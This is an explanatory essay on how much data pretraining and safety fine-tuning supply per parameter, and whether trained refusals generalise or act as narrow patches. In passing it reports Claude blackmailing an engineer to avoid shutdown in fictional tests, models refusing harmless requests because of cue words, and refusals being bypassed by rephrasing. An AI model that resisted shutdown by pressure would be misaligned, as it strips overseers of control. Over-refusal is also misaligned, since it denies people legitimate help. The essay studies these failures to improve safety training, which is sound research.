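# Data-to-parameter ratios in pretraining and safety fine-tuning, and whether trained refusals and values are patches or general rules

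## How much data each training stage supplies per parameter

A large language model is a program that predicts text, which it reads and writes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Its predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training covers all later stages and turns the model into an assistant by having it imitate example answers or by rewarding good ones. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training meant to teach refusals, honesty and other values.

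Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, while a safety fine-tuning dataset may contain a few million. One argument is that no model can store trillions of tokens as a list, so pretraining has to produce general rules. A model could easily store a few million tokens, so trained refusals and values might be a collection of special cases. Researchers disagree about whether that follows. Measuring the gap, first in tokens and then in bits, makes the disagreement easier to judge.

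### Why predicting text amounts to compressing it

Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text. Using arithmetic coding, the sender can transmit each actual token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. If the model gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 2,048, each token takes 11 bits. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p over the training text, which is the average code length per token, up to the choice of unit. A model that predicts better therefore gives a shorter code, a connection that goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948.

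The receiver also needs the model, and a model full of stored answers takes more bits to write down than a model with a short rule. The description length of a rule, or of a list of stored cases, is the number of bits needed to specify it so that it reproduces the data. For example, there are a million pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, and each sum takes up to 11 bits, so a complete list of sums takes about 11 million bits. A procedure for adding with carrying might take a few thousand. If there are only ten sums to reproduce, the list takes about 110 bits and is much shorter than the procedure. The critical dataset size is the size at which the general solution becomes shorter than the list.

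Training moves the weights step by step in whatever direction lowers the prediction error. It does not search for the shortest description of the data, and may well end with a clumsy one. Compression pressure, the advantage that training gives to a short general rule over a long list of stored cases, is a tendency, and its strength in real networks has to be measured by experiment.

### Patches and general rules

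A model might receive safety fine-tuning only on conversations, and decline when a user asks for instructions that would help to hurt many people. Suppose a developer later gives it tools to search, read files and run code, and during a long task it opens a to-do list that includes a request for the same instructions. The model may decline again. If it writes the instructions instead, its refusals depended on something that the conversations had in common and the task lacks, such as a person asking directly.

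A model that continues the list has learned a patch, a behaviour that appears only when the input shares a particular feature with the training examples. That feature, here the chat format, is the patch's cue. A general rule is a learned behaviour that follows the intended principle even on inputs unlike the training examples, so a model with a general rule declines in the file too.

A patch and a general rule give identical results on the training conversations, so neither the training error nor a test on similar conversations can distinguish them. An experiment has to vary danger and format independently, by giving the model the same dangerous request in chat and in a tool-using task, along with harmless requests in both. If the model refuses the dangerous requests and answers the harmless ones in both formats, that is evidence for a general rule, while refusing dangerous requests only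 in chat is evidence for a patch.

The harmless requests reveal a different fault, which is refusing because of particular words in a request. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down an ordinary request for help with web code, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. They attribute such errors to developers assembling post-training data from separate chunks, each aimed at one behaviour. A model can then learn to treat incidental features of a chunk as signals for that behaviour.

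A model might comply in the tool-using task because it failed to notice the danger when the request was inside a file, so the experiment needs a separate check that the model recognises the danger there. Passing the test shows only that refusal doesn't depend on the cue being tested. Requests also differ in language, length, topic, tone and much else, so "general rule" is a hypothesis that gains support with each test the model passes, and it can hold for some kinds of input and fail for others.

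Something close to the imagined case happened when Anthropic trained Claude 4. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the training environments for harmlessness were chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people used mainly in chat, but it was not enough for tests in which the model acted through tools. In fictional scenarios, Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely to blame. As in the imagined case, good behaviour trained in one format did not fully carry over to another. The difference is that nobody had asked Claude for anything dangerous, and the temptation came from the scenario itself.

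### Tokens per parameter

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. That is 1,875 tokens per parameter.

Kutasov and colleagues describe two safety datasets. The smaller has 3 million tokens of chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The larger has about 85 million tokens of invented scenarios in which the AI itself has the chance to act unethically in pursuit of a goal. Both sharply reduced misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the smaller set supplies 0.000375 tokens per parameter, or one token for every 2,667 parameters. Pretraining supplies five million times as many. The larger set supplies about 0.011 tokens per parameter, and pretraining supplies about 176,000 times as many.

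This example combines Meta's model with Anthropic's data, because Kutasov and colleagues give no parameter counts for the Claude models they trained. If those models have more than 8 billion parameters, their safety ratios are smaller than the ones given here. The factor of five million is more reliable because it depends only on the two token counts. But it overstates the gap between pretraining and safety data, since neither dataset is all of any model's safety data. Anthropic's safety training also includes synthetic documents about how Claude should behave and a range of reinforcement-learning environments. The experiments that compared the two datasets also started from Claude Sonnet 4, which had already gone through Anthropic's ordinary safety training.

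In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how to split a fixed amount of pretraining computation between a bigger model and more text, and arrived at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Developers have since gone far beyond that ratio, mainly because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run than a large one of the same quality. Morris and colleagues put contemporary models at 100 tokens per parameter or more.

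Ratios above 100 vary widely. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published their weights and training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.5 trillion for the 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model had about 850 tokens per parameter and the larger about 170, from much the same text. Any argument based on tokens per parameter has to account for the ratio falling as models within a family grow, since nobody would conclude from this that the larger model generalises worse.

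### From tokens to bits

Whether a dataset fits inside a model depends on how many bits each token carries and how many bits each parameter can hold. Morris and colleagues estimated the second quantity, which they call capacity.

It is hard to measure how much a model has memorised because a model can reproduce a string it never stored. A model that can add will complete "2 + 3 =" whether or not that sum occurred in its training data. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training on random strings, which have no pattern to generalise from. Each string was a sequence of 64 tokens picked from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries exactly 11 bits, a sequence carries 704, and a dataset of N sequences carries 704N. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the same dataset using the model's predictions. Any reduction below 704N must come from memorisation.

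They did this for networks of one to eight layers, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and for increasingly large datasets. The networks memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off. A network of 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 random sequences. Across the networks, the maximum averaged 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision, with individual values between 2.9 and 3.9, and the headline estimate is 3.6. Doubling the precision of the weights raised the average only to 3.8. Morris and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because ordinary training may not find the best way to store the data. They also note that Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier used a different method and estimated about 2 bits per parameter.

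Models can predict real text partly by generalising, so memorisation has to be measured differently there. Morris and colleagues trained models on 64-token passages of web text, after carefully removing duplicates. They compared each model with a reference model that had seen much more text, and counted as memorised only the bits that the smaller model saved on its own training passages beyond what the reference model saved. The models again memorised up to about their capacity. Once the data exceeded capacity, memorisation of individual passages declined and the error on unseen text began to fall. Around the point where the data matched capacity, this error rose before it fell, a pattern known as double descent.

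A second measurement is consistent with this. Given the first 32 tokens of a training passage, models with very small training sets could complete every passage. With larger sets, the success rate fell until it matched the rate on passages the model had never seen, so the remaining successes were good guesses rather than recall. Morris and colleagues theorise that a model that can no longer store its examples one by one has to share information between them. The timing fits this theory but does not settle the cause, since more text would help a model generalise for other reasons too.

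At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model holds about 29 billion bits. A dataset's size relative to that is

(tokens per parameter × bits per token) ÷ 3.6

and a dataset outgrows the model when the result passes 1. If a token of safety data carries 2 bits, which is an assumption, the 3-million-token set needs 6 million bits, or about 0.02% of capacity. The 85-million-token set needs about 0.6%. Pretraining text exceeds capacity about 520 times over even at 1 bit per token. Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter would have exceeded it more than five times at the same rate.

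These conclusions hardly depend on the assumed bits per token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, typical of recent models, storing text takes at most 17 bits per token on average, even if the text is random. At that rate, the 3-million-token set would still take up less than 0.2% of an 8-billion-parameter model's capacity, and the 85-million-token set about 5%. The 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text would fit only if they averaged less than 0.002 bits each. The model therefore has room for all of the safety data but not the pretraining text, though having room to memorise a dataset doesn't mean the model memorises it.

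### Where the arithmetic is weak

The capacity figure comes from networks of at most 20 million parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model is 400 times larger. Morris and colleagues used larger models only to test a formula that predicts, from the ratio of capacity to dataset size, how well an outsider could use a model's error on a text to tell whether the text was in its training data. On models of 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the predictions were within about three points where the task was nearly impossible or could be done almost perfectly, and were off by four to nine points in between. This indirectly supports the idea that capacity grows in proportion to parameters. The exact constant matters little here, because even at a tenth of the estimated capacity, the 3-million-token set would take up only 0.2%.

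A more serious objection is that a pretrained network already stores information. Morris and colleagues started from random weights, whereas safety fine-tuning starts from weights already trained on hundreds of times more text than they could store word for word. The 0.02% figure is a share of total capacity and doesn't measure how much is free, so new examples may have to displace something the network has already learned.

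Pretraining also reduces how much information a model must store for each new example, because the model can already predict most of the content. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of fine-tuning data by encoding it with the pretrained model, so the size counts only what the model could not already predict. The largest set, of school maths problems with worked solutions, came to about 30 million bits for SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, or about a hundredth of a bit per parameter. If the figure covers all 395,000 problems in the collection used, each problem took only about 76 bits, which is well under 1 bit per token for a solution of a hundred tokens or more. An estimate of 2 bits per token for safety data may therefore be too high, especially for stock refusals that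 resemble one another.

The number of parameters is ambiguous in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks but sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model has a total parameter count and a much smaller active count. For example, a model might have 400 billion parameters, with 40 billion active for any one token. If it is trained on 16 trillion tokens, it has 40 tokens per total parameter and 400 per active parameter. The total count seems the better guide to how much a model can store, since every parameter can hold information, but Morris and colleagues measured capacity only in ordinary networks.

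Developers also choose how many weights to train. Many freeze the original model and train adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. In the most common method, LoRA, the adapters amount to less than 1% of the model's parameters, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues note. With 80 million trainable weights on an 8-billion-parameter model, the 3-million-token set would fill 2% of the adapter's capacity at 2 bits per token, and the 85-million-token set about 59%. With 8 million trainable weights, the larger set would need almost six times the adapter's capacity. These figures apply a measurement made on whole networks to adapters, which nobody measured, and the model's behavior also depends heavily on the frozen weights. But if too little data per weight were the only reason fine-tuning produces patches, developers could fix the problem by training fewer weights.

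### How large post-training has become

The 3-million- and 85-million-token sets come from one company's experiments. Open models show how much post-training data developers use in practice, and how much of it concerns safety.

Tülu 3 is an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI for turning Llama 3.1 into an assistant. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that it uses over 939,000 example answers, of which more than 100,000, or roughly one in nine, concern safety. OLMo 2, the institute's own model of that generation, learned from a set of example answers of the same size. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists a further 378,000 preference comparisons, which teach the model to favour one answer over another, and 29,900 reinforcement learning problems, where the model is rewarded for writing correct answers. The pretraining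 text took up 22.4 terabytes.

By Olmo 3, a generation later, the total had more than doubled, but the safety part had not grown. For the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons in writing before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues list 2,268,468 prompts in the imitation stage. Three safety collections account for 89,642 of them, just under 4%. The team reused the safety prompts from Tülu 3 and had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new answers with reasoning. The version of Olmo 3 that answers directly was trained in a similar way. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows that version's recipe and reports 2.1 million examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety collections, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

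These counts are in prompts. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per answer, the answers to the 89,642 safety prompts would total about 90 million tokens, or 0.013 per parameter. That is close to the ratio for Anthropic's 85-million-token set on an 8-billion-parameter model, so the mixed example gives a fair idea of the scale.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the total data for all of post-training at 37.5 billion tokens for SmolLM3 and 45 billion for the Olmo 3 family. The table lists these totals with the pretraining and safety figures. The row for Olmo 3's post-training is an upper limit because it treats the whole family's data as if the 7-billion-parameter model received all of it.

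| Training data | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of capacity at 1 bit per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, all stages before post-training | 11.2 trillion | 3,733 | 1,037 |
| Llama 3 8B, pretraining | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 521 |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 847 | 235 |
| SmolLM3 3B, post-training | 37.5 billion | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-training | up to 45 billion | 6.4 | 1.8 |
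| 85-million-token safety set on an 8B model | 85 million | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 3-million-token safety set on an 8B model | 3 million | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

Post-training in these two models uses 100 to 300 times less data than pretraining, a much smaller gap than a factor of five million. If each token took 1 bit to store, the post-training data would not fit in the model. This estimate is uncertain, because a pretrained model can already predict much of the post-training text well, and at half a bit per token Olmo 3's 45 billion tokens would just fit. Post-training data as a whole may therefore be too large to memorise in full, though the safety data is easily small enough.

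Reinforcement learning goes further in the same direction, at least in computation. Ettinger and colleagues report that the main pretraining of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took 9.5 days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024. After the first release, they continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 processors. This continuation alone works out to about 12% of the processor time used for the main pretraining, and performance was still improving when they stopped. Developers of the largest commercial models do not publish comparable breakdowns, but Kutasov and colleagues write that laboratories have "really started scaling" reinforcement learning on outcomes. They warn against assuming that standard safety datasets will keep generalising as well as they have.

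Tokens per parameter is a poor measure of how much data reinforcement learning supplies, because the model writes the text itself and a billion tokens may bring in very little outside information. A verdict of right or wrong on an answer carries at most one bit, however long the answer is. Reinforcement learning can therefore use a sizeable fraction of the computation used in pretraining, yet it may supply less information per parameter than a modest set of example answers.

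It can also change safety behaviour without adding any examples to the safety set. Over the longer reinforcement-learning run, the Olmo 3 model's average on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Ettinger and colleagues stress the run's gains in maths, reasoning and instruction following, but the training data also included general chat, which may have contained requests that a model should refuse. Either way, counting the examples a developer labels as safety data can miss some of the training that affects how safely the model behaves.

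## The view that small safety datasets produce patches

A few million tokens of safety data would fill a fraction of a percent of a large model's capacity, and many researchers think training on so little changes the pretrained model very little. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) calls alignment after pretraining "a superficial fix" and compares it to putting lipstick on a pig. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes it as "fundamentally shallow". According to *Safety Pretraining* (2025), safety alignment "at best modifies the few initial generation tokens", meaning the opening words of an answer. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, quoted by Willison (2024), said of GPT-4 that it's easy to make a model "look like it's aligned", but that it may answer a question it previously refused if someone rephrases it.

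Not all of these writers are concerned with dataset size. Aydin and colleagues object to training values into a model after it has formed its skills. They would rewrite the pretraining text as the first-person experience of a single "I", with values in it from the first token. They also quote Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton dismissing reinforcement learning from human feedback, but neither remark is about how much data the method uses. A forum post, *Narrow finetuning is different*, comes closer to the question of size, suggesting that post-training at the leading companies is "likely much narrower than pretraining" and that this may make its results brittle.

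The version of the view that concerns data-to-parameter ratios is an argument about cost:

1. Storing cases one by one costs more with every example.
2. A general rule costs the same however many examples it covers.
3. Training favours the cheaper solution.
4. Safety datasets are small, and a large model has ample capacity to store them.
5. Therefore safety fine-tuning produces stored cases or narrow cues, and not a general rule.

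*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, contrasts "a terabit of weights" with the "gigabit or megabit" of data used to update them. It concludes that developers can often train a small adapter instead of the whole model. Drawing a conclusion about values from this difference in size also requires the other premises.

### When a rule costs less than a list

Suppose a dataset has N examples, storing each one takes b bits, and the general rule takes K bits. The list costs N × b bits, so the rule is cheaper once

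N > K / b

The right-hand side is the critical dataset size in its simplest form. Suppose a model only has to learn whether to refuse or answer each of 10,000 prompts. If refusals and answers are equally common, each decision takes 1 bit, so the full list of decisions takes 10,000 bits. A 500-bit rule, about 60 characters of plain text, is shorter than the list once there are more than 500 examples, and at 10,000 it is a twentieth of the list's length. A 50,000-bit rule, about two pages of text, is five times as long as the list and becomes the shorter option only after 50,000 examples. The argument for patches therefore holds for this dataset if the rule is the long one, but fails if it is the short one. If only one prompt in nine calls for a refusal, each decision takes about half a bit, and both thresholds roughly double.

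The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold the 10,000-bit list almost three million times over. A model ten times larger could hold ten times as many copies, but the rule would start to take fewer bits than the list at the same number of examples. The parameter count determines whether the model can memorise the list, but N, b and K determine whether memorising takes fewer bits than learning the rule, so "small" in the fourth premise has to mean small compared with K/b.

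Nobody knows K for a principle such as "do not help people to cause serious harm". At 1 bit each, the 89,642 safety prompts in one version of Olmo 3 would be more than enough to make a 50,000-bit rule worthwhile. A 500,000-bit rule would need over five times as many. The ratio of tokens to parameters does not help us choose between these cases.

### Memorising and generalising in a small network

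It isn't obvious that training a network would favour the solution that takes fewer bits to describe. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a mechanism by which it might. In grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2021, a small network learns its training examples perfectly but does badly on others, and then, after much more training, starts to get the others right too. This is puzzling because the network already got its training examples right, so it isn't clear what further training had left to improve.

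Varma and colleagues mainly studied addition modulo 113, in which the network adds two whole numbers below 113 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small network of the kind used in language models, on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They use "circuit" loosely for any mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into answers, and they distinguish memorising circuits, which store the training answers, from generalising circuits, which calculate answers.

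Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how the network does the calculation. It represents each number as a rotation, combines the two rotations, and compares the result with every candidate answer. For numbers a and b, the score of candidate c is a sum of terms of the form cos(ω(a + b − c)), for a few frequencies ω that are multiples of 2π/113. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer, and some are almost certainly much smaller when it is not.

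These scores are called logits, and a higher logit means a more confident answer. Even when every training answer is right, raising the correct logit lowers the prediction error a little further. Larger weights generally produce larger logits. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushes the other way, so training minimises

prediction error + α × ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as the strength of the output it produces for a given weight size. If a network contains both kinds of circuit, training can reduce the total by strengthening the more efficient one and letting the other shrink, although the answers on the training examples stay the same.

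Generalisation arrives late only if the generalising circuit also develops more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation that used two fixed lookup tables in place of real circuits. The simulation reproduced the delay when the generalising table was more efficient but learned more slowly. It generalised from the start when both tables were learned at the same speed, and never generalised when the generalising table was less efficient.

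A memorising circuit has to grow with nearly every new example, while a procedure for adding handles new examples without growing. Memorising should therefore be more efficient only below some critical dataset size. This is the same comparison between a list and a rule as before, but measured in weight size instead of bits.

Varma and colleagues measured separately how large a network's weights must be to memorise and to generalise. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. They trained others on large datasets and kept only the networks in which the rotation method accounted for more than 95% of the output. As the datasets grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given logit, but the generalising networks did not. The results varied a good deal with the random starting weights, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than generalising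 ones.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and middling accuracy, which they call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended that way, and their main example reached 83% accuracy on unseen pairs. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. Six out of 200 is not many, but the prediction was unusual, and they note that their theory allows semi-grokking but does not strictly require it.

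The network's stated dimensions imply about 227,000 weights. At 3.6 bits each, they could hold roughly 800,000 bits, about nine times the 87,000 needed to store the answers to all 12,769 pairs. Even with room to memorize every answer, the network learned to calculate them when given enough examples. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports a threshold in data coverage for a network of only 12,000 parameters, and attributes the threshold to Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size.

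### What happens when a trained network gets less data

In the experiment most like fine-tuning, Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they had generalised and could add any pair, then continued training them on a small subset of it. Every example in the subset fit the rule the networks had learned, so they already answered all of them correctly. But with so few examples, memorising is more efficient than calculating. The researchers therefore predicted that training would gradually replace the calculation with stored answers, which they called ungrokking.

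As predicted, with small enough subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to almost nothing, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. The switch from keeping the rule to losing it happened over a narrow range of subset sizes. It did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as they had also predicted, because the penalty applies to both circuits and its strength doesn't change which is more efficient. Tests on nine other tasks gave broadly similar results.

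Fine-tuning and ungrokking both start from a network that has learned something general from a lot of data, then continue training on much less, whereas ordinary grokking and semi-grokking start from random weights. Forgetting in neural networks usually involves new material interfering with the old, but in the ungrokking experiments the researchers only removed examples. By the same mechanism, a model fine-tuned on a few thousand correct refusals could come to rely less on the broad understanding of harm it acquired in pretraining, even though none of the refusals contradicts that understanding.

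The same runs also provide evidence against the patch view. One network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy on unseen pairs. Networks that had already learned the rule still reached 70% after further training on only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds. A threshold measured on networks trained from scratch may therefore be far too high for a pretrained model.

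Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, got networks to generalise from even less data by using a teacher trained on a related rule. The teacher was a network trained to add modulo 113. A new network then learned to add modulo 107 from the teacher's output probabilities as well as from the correct answers. With 20% of the pairs, networks without a teacher had not generalised after 30,000 iterations, while networks with one generalised quickly. A teacher's probabilities carry more information than the correct answers alone, so this is not quite learning from a small dataset. Another of their experiments is closer to fine-tuning. They continued training the modulo-113 network itself on modulo 107, and it learned the new task quickly, but without a teacher it forgot the old one.

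### Whether fine-tuning favours the cheaper solution

Varma and colleagues trained for a very long time with unusually strong weight decay. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1.0, which in the usual implementation shrink every weight by 0.1% per step. One of their networks generalised well by about step 6,000. Over that many steps, decay would shrink a weight to 0.25% of its original size if the prediction error did nothing to maintain it.

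For comparison, in a hypothetical fine-tuning run with a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight decay of 0.1 and 3,000 steps, decay would shrink an unused weight by 0.3%, so an inefficient solution would remain almost unchanged. If real fine-tuning is similar, weight decay creates very little compression pressure.

Fine-tuning also makes few passes through the data. Each step in Varma and colleagues' experiments was a full pass, and some of the ungrokking runs lasted 100,000 steps. Thinking Machines' main supervised experiments made only one pass through the Tülu 3 data and part of a reasoning dataset. In a single pass, a stored answer helps only if the same example appears again, and the error on later examples falls only if something learned from earlier ones carries over. The error in those experiments did keep falling, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Stored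 cases alone can't easily explain that, though a narrow cue would carry over just as a general rule would. Small adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their size, which suggests that the amount worth learning kept growing with the data, so a single rule of fixed size is also too simple a description.

Weight decay is probably not the only source of compression pressure. Researchers have seen grokking without it, though more slowly and with more difficulty, and Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. Singh and colleagues claim to have ruled out weight decay as the main explanation, because their networks generalised without it, even as the weights grew. But those networks learned from a teacher. Networks trained with neither a teacher nor weight decay, on 30% of the pairs, did not generalise within 15,000 iterations. The results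 show that weight decay isn't necessary, but not how much pressure ordinary training exerts without it.

It is also unclear how far any of this applies outside arithmetic. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed. Varma and colleagues give a plausible reason. Modular addition has one group of fast, inefficient circuits and one group of slow, efficient ones, with nothing between them. A language model has many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. It could still have a critical dataset size without any sudden jump in performance, but that size would be much harder to detect.

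When a training run is too short for compression pressure to matter much, the outcome may depend on which solution the model learns first. The arithmetic networks memorised first, so the patch view could be right about fine-tuning even if compression pressure is not the main reason. But those networks started from random weights, and a pretrained model that already represents harm might learn the general solution faster.

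### How much information an example answer carries

Treating each example as a single decision is a convenient simplification with some support. *Beyond Safe Data* cites work by Li and Kim (2026) that treats safety alignment as an implicit choice between two categories. But developers train on written responses, as *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that each token carries about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. At that rate, a 300-token answer carries 900 bits, and a list of only 56 answers would be longer than a 50,000-bit rule.

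This is too generous to the rule, because knowing that a request calls for refusal does not determine the wording of the answer. Let r be the number of bits per answer that the model would still have to store once it knew the rule. The list costs N × b and the rule costs K + N × r, so the rule is cheaper when

N > K / (b − r)

The threshold depends on how much of each answer the rule explains. If the rule settles only whether to refuse, b − r is 1 bit and the threshold goes back to 50,000 examples, however long the answers are. If the answers also give reasons, and the rule accounts for 50 of the 900 bits in each answer, the threshold falls to 1,000.

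Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train a model on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. Each verdict of right or wrong carries at most 1 bit, so the training supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter they tried, with about 3 million weights, learned as well as the full model. But such figures are a poor guide to how well a method works. Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, observes that by this accounting, repeatedly imitating a model's own successful answers should easily beat reinforcement learning, but in practice it does worse. An estimate of K or b should therefore count for little on its own when predicting what safety training will produce.

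### Stored cases and narrow cues

The argument's conclusion that a model will learn "stored cases or narrow cues" groups together two outcomes that affect new requests differently. A model that had only stored 10,000 refusals would treat any new request as it did before safety training. Assistants regularly refuse requests that appear nowhere in their training data, so stored cases can't be the whole explanation. A cue, such as a topic, a format or a particular word, is itself a short rule that applies to any number of new requests, including ones where refusing is a mistake.

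Suppose a 50-bit cue gives the right decision on 98% of the 10,000 prompts. Recording which 200 are exceptions takes about 1,400 more bits. The table compares this with the alternatives and shows what happens if the dataset grows to 400,000 prompts of the same kind.

| What the model learns | Bits at 10,000 prompts | Bits at 400,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| List of decisions | 10,000 | 400,000 |
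| Cue that fails on 2% of prompts, plus exceptions | 1,460 | 56,600 |
| Cue that never fails in training | 50 | 50 |
| Short general rule | 500 | 500 |
| Long general rule | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The long general rule takes less information to encode than the list alone at 50,000 prompts, and less than the imperfect cue at about 350,000. More examples lengthen the list, but they add to the cue's encoding only if some of them are exceptions to it. If the cue never fails in training, neither its encoding nor the general rule's grows, so there is no critical dataset size at which the general rule becomes the shorter of the two.

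Experiments suggest that safety-trained models rely more on cues than on a memorised list of queries to refuse. *Safety Mirage* (2025) examined models that take both images and text and that seemed robust after safety fine-tuning. Their behaviour depended partly on individual words in the question that happened to be associated with refusing or answering in the safety data. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many safety examples to a fine-tuning set could make a model reject harmless queries. A crude cue could have this effect, as could an even cruder general shift towards refusing, but a longer list of memorised refusals would affect only the queries on it.

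*Narrow finetuning is different* suggests why such mistakes survive training. When the data covers only a narrow range of situations, most of the model's behaviour doesn't affect the training error, so training doesn't correct a cue that misfires elsewhere. A model's spare capacity doesn't keep the damage local either. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues point to several studies in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples changed the model's behaviour far outside that set. They contrast these findings with the natural expectation that a very large model should absorb a few new examples without changing its unrelated behaviour.

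## The view that pretraining makes the general rule the easier one to learn

Changes that spread this far from a narrow set of examples are hard to reconcile with the argument that compares how much a model must learn for a list of cases and for a general rule, because that argument assumes the rule is learned from scratch. Fine-tuning starts with a pretrained model, which has already learned from an enormous amount of writing about harm, honesty, and what kinds of people do what kinds of things. On a second view, such a model already contains most of what a general rule about refusing needs. Fine-tuning then only has to make a small adjustment, which may be easier to learn than a list or a narrow cue.

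### The length of a rule given the pretrained model

K in the earlier formulas, the number of bits in the general rule, should count only the bits that the pretrained model still lacks. The length of a description depends on what its reader already knows. "Translate this into French" is a short instruction for somebody who speaks French, but anyone else would also need a grammar and a dictionary. Similarly, a rule that takes two pages to write out might take one line if the model already has a concept of serious harm and only has to connect it to refusing.

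A rough calculation shows how much this could shorten the rule. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) split the internal activity of OpenAI's GPT-4o into 2.1 million features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular topic, tone or kind of speaker. Picking one of these features takes 21 bits. Suppose that ten features together capture the harm a model should refuse to help with. Fine-tuning then has to specify which ten, and how strongly each should push towards a refusal. If each strength takes 16 bits, the whole rule takes about 370 bits. A list of individual decisions, at 1 bit each, becomes longer than this rule after about 370 examples, compared with 50,000 for the two-page rule.

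Pretraining also reduces the number of bits needed to specify a cue. On the same assumptions, a feature for "a user is asking directly in a chat" would take 37 bits, so a patch that relies on this cue is still shorter than the general rule if the cue never fails in the training data. But far fewer exceptions are now enough to make the general rule shorter. In the earlier example, the 50,000-bit rule became shorter than an imperfect cue only once about 7,000 prompts contradicted the cue. For a 370-bit rule, about 35 exceptions among 10,000 prompts are enough.

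The calculation also assumes that the model's concept of harm matches the developer's. If they differ, fine-tuning may produce a short rule that generalises widely but in the wrong way.

### How few numbers fine-tuning needs

Evidence that fine-tuning needs little information is older than ChatGPT. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few numbers they could adjust and still teach a pretrained model a new task. They froze the model's original weights, θ₀, and trained only a short list of d numbers, v. A fixed random transformation P spread the effect of those numbers over all the weights:

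θ = θ₀ + P(v)

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of dimensions, d, in which fine-tuning achieves 90% of the full fine-tuning score. For RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, d was about 207 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 774 for judging whether two questions do.

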